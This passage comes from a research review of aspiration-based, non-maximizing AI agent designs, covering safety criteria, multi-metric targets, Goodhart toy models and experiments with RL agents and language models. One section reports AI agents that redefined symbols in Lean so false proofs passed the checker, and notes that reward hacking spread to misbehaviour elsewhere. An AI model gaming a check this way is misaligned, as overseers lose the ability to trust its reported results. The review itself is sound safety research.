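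The drawback is that the agent will sometimes take the action that looks worst. Heitzig's filtering method reduces this risk. The agent first discards every action that scores outside the lowest tenth of the range on one criterion. It may then filter by other criteria before making a soft choice among the remaining actions.

### Scores that look further ahead

The third post refers to a planned post on more farsighted criteria. The sequence's index, *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*, doesn't list it, but Dima and colleagues develop some of these criteria in their 2024 paper.

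Their main example is disordering potential, which is the highest Shannon entropy of future events that the agent could cause if it tried to make them as unpredictable as possible. The idea is that an agent should avoid states from which a malfunction, or a change of aims, could throw the world into disorder. The potential of a state *s* is

*H*(*s*) = log Σ exp *H*(*s*, *a*),

where the sum runs over the available actions *a*. The potential of an action, *H*(*s*, *a*), is the average of −log *P*(*s*′) + *H*(*s*′) over the possible next states *s*′, where *P*(*s*′) is the probability of reaching *s*′. The agent can compute all this by working backward, as it does for the feasibility intervals.

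In the shopping example, exp *H* is the effective number of possible futures. It is one if the agent stays home and two if it walks, since it can then buy one pack or two. It is three if the agent takes public transport, because an agent trying to cause as much disorder as possible would toss a coin at the market to decide how many packs to buy, so that arriving late, buying one pack and buying two would each have probability 1/3. The criterion therefore favors staying home over walking, and walking over public transport.

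But a predictable future can still be terrible. An action certain to destroy the market, and so rule out every later choice, would leave one possible future and score as well as staying home. Heitzig's third post also mentions the expected distance between the initial and final states of the world. This criterion could give destroying the market a bad score if somebody supplies a measure of distance that puts a ruined market far from an intact one. Dima and colleagues also suggest penalizing departures from a default policy, perhaps one learned by watching people do similar tasks. They recommend a soft choice based on such criteria, for the same reason as Heitzig. The group's theorems guarantee that the agent meets its target whichever criteria it uses, but they don't show that a good score on any of them makes harm unlikely.

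### Several metrics at once

Heitzig and colleagues sketched a version for several metrics in their *Outlook* post, and Dima and colleagues worked it out in the paper, which has a corrected version from February 2025. The set of acceptable combinations has to be convex, which means it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points. The order for ten pieces of fruit meets this condition, but a customer can't use this form to order ten apples or ten oranges but no mixture, because that set isn't convex.

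The results that the agent can achieve on average form an interval if there is one metric, but with *d* metrics they form a *d*-dimensional shape that may have a very large number of corners. Dima and colleagues avoid computing the whole shape by working with a simplex inside it, which is a triangle for two metrics and a tetrahedron for three. A simplex has only *d* + 1 corners, each the expected result of one reference policy. This makes the calculation much easier, but the agent loses some feasible options.

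At every step, the agent picks one candidate action freely and one more in the direction of each corner. For each candidate, it shifts the target set, and shrinks it if necessary, to fit inside that action's simplex. It then calculates probabilities for the candidates that keep the average result within the current target set and make the freely chosen action as likely as possible.

The agent can use safety criteria to choose every candidate, but it has fewer options for the corner candidates because they must cancel out any bias from the free choice. If the agent has a single metric and its free choice would overshoot the target, it has to mix in an action that undershoots. A cautious free choice therefore doesn't ensure cautious behavior, because the only action available to offset it might be reckless.

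Dima and colleagues prove that suitable probabilities always exist and that the expected Totals end up in the target set, provided the model is correct and the reference simplex contains a suitable point of the set. They also prove limits on most of the computation. For example, if the target set is itself a simplex, the time for choosing an action grows at most in proportion to *d*⁴ times the number of actions, where *d* is the number of metrics and the numerical precision is fixed. Doubling the number of metrics would multiply this limit by sixteen.

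Dima, Heitzig and their co-authors have no such limit for finding the reference policies. The *Outlook* post proposed policies that maximize various weighted sums of the metrics. In the paper, the agent starts from an achievable point in the target set and looks for policies whose expected results lie in various directions from it, until *d* + 1 of these results surround the point. This search still optimizes, but for direction rather than distance, so the policies it finds may be less extreme.

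Dima and colleagues conjecture that the average number of attempts grows in proportion to the number of metrics, *d*. They tested this on random environments with ten time steps, two actions per state and two possible results per action, running 1,000 simulations for each number of metrics from one to eight. The average always stayed below 2*d* + 1, which is seventeen attempts for eight metrics. This is encouraging, but changes in different metrics were independent of each other in these environments. In real tasks they are often linked, like apples bought and money spent, and the search might take longer.

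The version with several metrics is the closest the group comes to a safety guarantee. If a metric records whether an event happens, its expected Total is the probability of that event. A user can then require at least a 95% chance of success and at most a 1% chance of a specified accident, and the theorem covers both requirements. However, it covers only accidents that somebody thought to list and that the model predicts correctly, and the agent may still take the full 1% risk.

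The choice of limits therefore matters a great deal. The second post describes a hypothetical apple-shopping task with the extra condition that the 5% quantile of the number of surviving humans is at least 8 billion. Taken literally, this would permit a shopping trip with almost a 5% chance of leaving fewer than 8 billion people alive.

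## What toy models and experiments show

There is a fair amount of evidence that maximizing a flawed proxy does harm, but very little that an agent with a target for the same proxy does better. The case for targets depends on both claims.

### Shopping with the wrong values

In an appendix to the sequence, *Damages from misaligned optimization*, SatisfIA tested two small models of an agent that maximizes an imperfect estimate of what people want. In the first, the agent spends a household's budget. The household's true utility, leaving out a constant, is

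*u* = Σ *c*ⱼ log *f*ⱼ,

where *f*ⱼ is the share of the budget that goes to good *j* and *c*ⱼ is how much the household values that good. Because of the logarithm, each extra euro spent on a good is worth less than the last, and buying none of a good that the household values is infinitely bad. The best plan is to divide the budget in proportion to the values. If the true values of two goods are 3 and 6, the first should get a third of the money. An agent that believes the values are 0.2 and 1.2 gives it only a seventh.

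The parameter σ sets how large such errors tend to be. About a third of the estimates are too high or too low by a factor of more than 2.7 at σ = 1, and by a factor of more than 20 at σ = 3. The team generated many households and many sets of estimates, ranked random spending plans by estimated utility, and calculated the average true utility at each rank.

At σ = 1, there was no Goodhart effect. True utility rose all the way up the ranking, from about −50 for the plan 200th from the bottom to about −37 for the top plan. At σ = 3, true utility rose until about the 95th percentile and then fell sharply among the top 50 plans, so an agent that always chose the 95th-percentile plan would do better than a maximizer.

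The case for targets depends on the second result, which appeared only with very bad estimates. At σ = 1, where estimates are already quite inaccurate, an agent that aimed for the 95th percentile would do worse than a maximizer. A user who doesn't know how bad the estimates are can't tell which situation applies.

SatisfIA also points out that a maximizer could correct for the errors itself. Suppose the errors have a spread of σ = 3 and the true values have a spread of only 1 on the same scale. If the household seems to value one good 20 times as much as a typical one, a Bayesian agent would treat it as worth only about 1.35 times as much, because most such extreme estimates are mistakes. The team thinks this agent would show no Goodhart effect if its beliefs about the spread and the errors were correct, but might if they were wrong. The model therefore supports being modest about one's estimates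 at least as much as it supports targets.

### Learning from twenty examples

In the appendix's second model, five quantities describe the state of the world, and the true utility function is a random polynomial in them. A person ranks twenty example states, with small errors, and the agent fits a utility function to the ranking. SatisfIA ran this 100 times and checked where the state the agent rated highest among 1,000 new ones ranked by true utility.

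The favorite was among the worst fifth in about a quarter of the runs. SatisfIA calls this worse than random, since a random choice would land there 20% of the time. But over 100 runs, random choices would do at least this badly about one time in eight, so the difference may well be luck. The favorite was also among the best tenth in about a quarter of the runs, two and a half times the rate expected by chance, and luck is not a good explanation for a difference that large.

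The agent's poor performance isn't surprising, because it had only twenty ranked examples from which to infer the 1,024 coefficients in the random part of the polynomial. Maximizing such a guess is risky. Testing whether a moderate target would work better would require comparing the agent's favorite state with states it ranked somewhat lower, but the appendix discusses only the favorite.

### Leaving something out

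A proxy can also omit something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several desirable attributes and limited resources, so that more of one eventually means less of another. A robot maximizes a proxy that counts only some of these attributes. If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because as long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the robot can reduce it and use the freed resources to increase one that the proxy counts.

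"The informal case for aspiration-based AI agents" uses the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being. The table compares a maximizer with two agents that must bring the sum of revenue and engagement to 10.

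| Outcome | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Maximizer | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Target of 10, smallest possible change | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Target of 10, no regard for the rest | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With a target of 10, an agent can reach the best possible outcome, but it can also do worse than the maximizer. The difference between the last two rows comes entirely from how the agent chooses among acceptable outcomes, and SatisfIA's design uses its safety criteria to make that choice. The target of 10 is also a lucky one, since a target of 14.1 would force the agent to do exactly what the maximizer does. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves see their results as support for limiting an agent's impact and for letting people revise its objective as it works.

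They also prove that, under a certain mathematical condition, maximizing any incomplete proxy can make true utility as low as you like. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth agrees that maximizing proxies is often harmful but finds this theorem less alarming than it looks, because it applies only if some omitted attribute can fall far enough. In one of Neth's examples, an agent maximizes happiness and ignores beauty, and the two end up adding to about 4.25. That is a loss if the world started with 3 of each, for a total of 6, but a gain if it started with 2 of each, for a total of 4. The condition also excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get.

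Neth replaces it with a more plausible condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some attribute omitted from the proxy is currently above its minimum and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. Under this condition, maximizing the proxy will eventually make things worse than they are now, though the argument doesn't establish how soon.

Neth's most promising remedy, "chill optimization", is to pursue the proxy until things start getting worse, then stop and look for a better proxy. An aspiration sets the stopping point in advance, which removes the need to notice the decline in time but requires someone to guess where the decline will begin.

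*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a bleaker conclusion about very capable agents. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless people have given it an astronomical amount of information about what they want. Without that information, it would do better to ignore the proxy. An agent with limited capabilities can improve on the status quo even if its proxy is only modestly informative. The paper models limited capabilities by keeping the agent from fully maximizing the proxy. This is less like an aspiration than like the soft maximization that Heitzig and Potham later adopted.

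### Cheating on a pass-or-fail test

These models all concern agents that over-optimize a number, unlike a recent case that The Next Web reported in *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. The agents were trying to prove mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. One agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a conjecture so that the statement became trivially true while its text stayed the same, and the checker accepted the result. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found the fraudulent ones. Before long the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

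This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure is for. It may have effects beyond the task. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic found that language models that learn reward hacking in training also misbehave in unrelated contexts. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, follows up on that finding.

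The Lean case is good evidence that flawed proxies cause trouble in practice, but poor evidence that aspirations would help. Aspirations protect against pushing a measure to extremes, but this measure already has an upper limit, because a proof either passes the checker or doesn't. They don't protect against a measure that is easy to satisfy falsely, so an agent that aspired to get 34 proofs accepted could do so by cheating. Safety criteria might not help either, since cheating by redefining a symbol changes very little in the world.

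### Training agents to hit a target

Dumas's experiments, which predate the project's move from reinforcement learning to planning, tested whether an agent can learn to aim for a given total reward. In Q-learning, an agent estimates the future reward each action will bring, called its Q-value, and normally prefers the action with the highest Q-value. Dumas's simplest variant instead aims for a value a fixed fraction λ of the way from the lowest Q-value to the highest. This makes the agent less extreme, but λ poorly predicts the total reward it gets. In one small example where the highest possible total is 20, the average total is 20λ², so an agent with λ = 0.5 averages 5 rather than 10.

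Dumas therefore gave the agent a target for its total reward and tried two ways of updating that target. A "hard update" subtracts each reward from the target as it arrives, which can leave the agent with an impossible target. Suppose the target is 10 and the agent has an even chance of getting 15 on its first move. It can't give back the surplus if it gets 15, and it can still get exactly 10 otherwise, so its average is 12.5. "Aspiration rescaling" avoids this by keeping the target within the range that the agent can still achieve, much like the group's later planning algorithm.

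*Satisficing Reinforcement learning* (Dumas, 2023) tested neural-network versions of aspiration-based agents in three environments: a repeated choice between options with noisy payoffs, a boat race on a grid, and an empty room the agent has to cross. Most results are averages over ten training runs. Aspiration rescaling should have been more accurate, but it was unstable, and hard updates worked better.

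*Aspiration-based Q-Learning* explains that a maximizer only has to identify the best action, while rescaling requires accurate estimates of how good each action is. If every Q-value is half its correct value, a maximizer still makes the right choice, but an agent with a target of 5 might pick an action that it expects to bring 5 and get 10. Q-values tend to be too low early in training, so in one version the agents started by choosing the maximizing actions, which Dumas wanted them to avoid.

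Rescaling did better with more training. In a later version that learned an upper and a lower bound separately, it caught up with hard updates in the first two environments after a million steps. It still did badly in the empty room, but the ordinary maximizing algorithm was also unstable there, and Dumas had no time to tune it. This was Dumas's first reinforcement learning project, so the failures are weak evidence of what a more experienced team could achieve.

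Dumas measured only how close the average reward came to the target, so even a complete success would not have shown whether agents that hit their targets do less damage than maximizers.

### Asking language models to hold a target

Developers can also tell a language model what the target is. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this with Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024. In one task, the model had to keep a randomly drifting level near a target. At each of 100 steps, it chose how much to add, and it lost points if the level was more than 10 away from the target. Both models mostly succeeded.

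The language models often failed when there were two independent levels, each with a target of 100. In one run, GPT-4o mini held both levels close to their targets for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second until it was more than 200 above its target. In another, it mostly increased its additions to the second level by five at a time, and that level ended almost 11,000 above its target. By then the penalty was about 110,000 points per step, while the largest addition had earned 325 points.

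Pihlakas and Kuriakose see a resemblance to runaway optimizers but don't settle on a cause. They suggest, among other explanations, that the models were copying their own recent actions. In that case, the models added more each time because they had done so before, not because they were maximizing anything. The models also earned points for every unit they added, so the task didn't purely test whether they could hold a target. Pihlakas and Kuriakose ran each model ten times on each task and searched the logs by hand for failures, but they didn't report how common the failures were. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable and may not behave this way.

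The results suggest that writing a target into a prompt isn't enough to create an aspiration-based agent. A one-line program that tops up each level to 100 and otherwise does nothing would keep both levels near their targets almost all the time. This supports SatisfIA's preference for hand-written decision algorithms, at least in tasks simple enough for someone to write one.

Language models can also fall short of a target. *Push Your Agent* (2026) asked agents for a set number of valid items, and many that could find 10 failed when asked for 50 or 100. GPT-4.1 mini in a standard agent framework succeeded in 8% of tasks, and 92% of its submissions were duplicates. With the paper's method for enforcing the count, the same model succeeded in 72% of tasks and submitted no duplicates. Developers can make an agent much better at reaching a target without replacing its model. The study didn't test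 whether agents with a target cause less harm.

No published experiment seems to compare an aspiration-based agent with a maximizer on safety. SatisfIA's website lists simulations in gridworlds among the project's methods but gives no results. Dima and colleagues measured computing effort in their simulations, the fourteen-apples trial had no maximizer, and Heitzig and Potham tested a soft maximizer in their gridworld. In a fair comparison, researchers would give both agents the same flawed metric and judge them on something the metric leaves out. In a boat race, for example, they could reward the agents for collecting bonuses along the course and separately record how often each finished.
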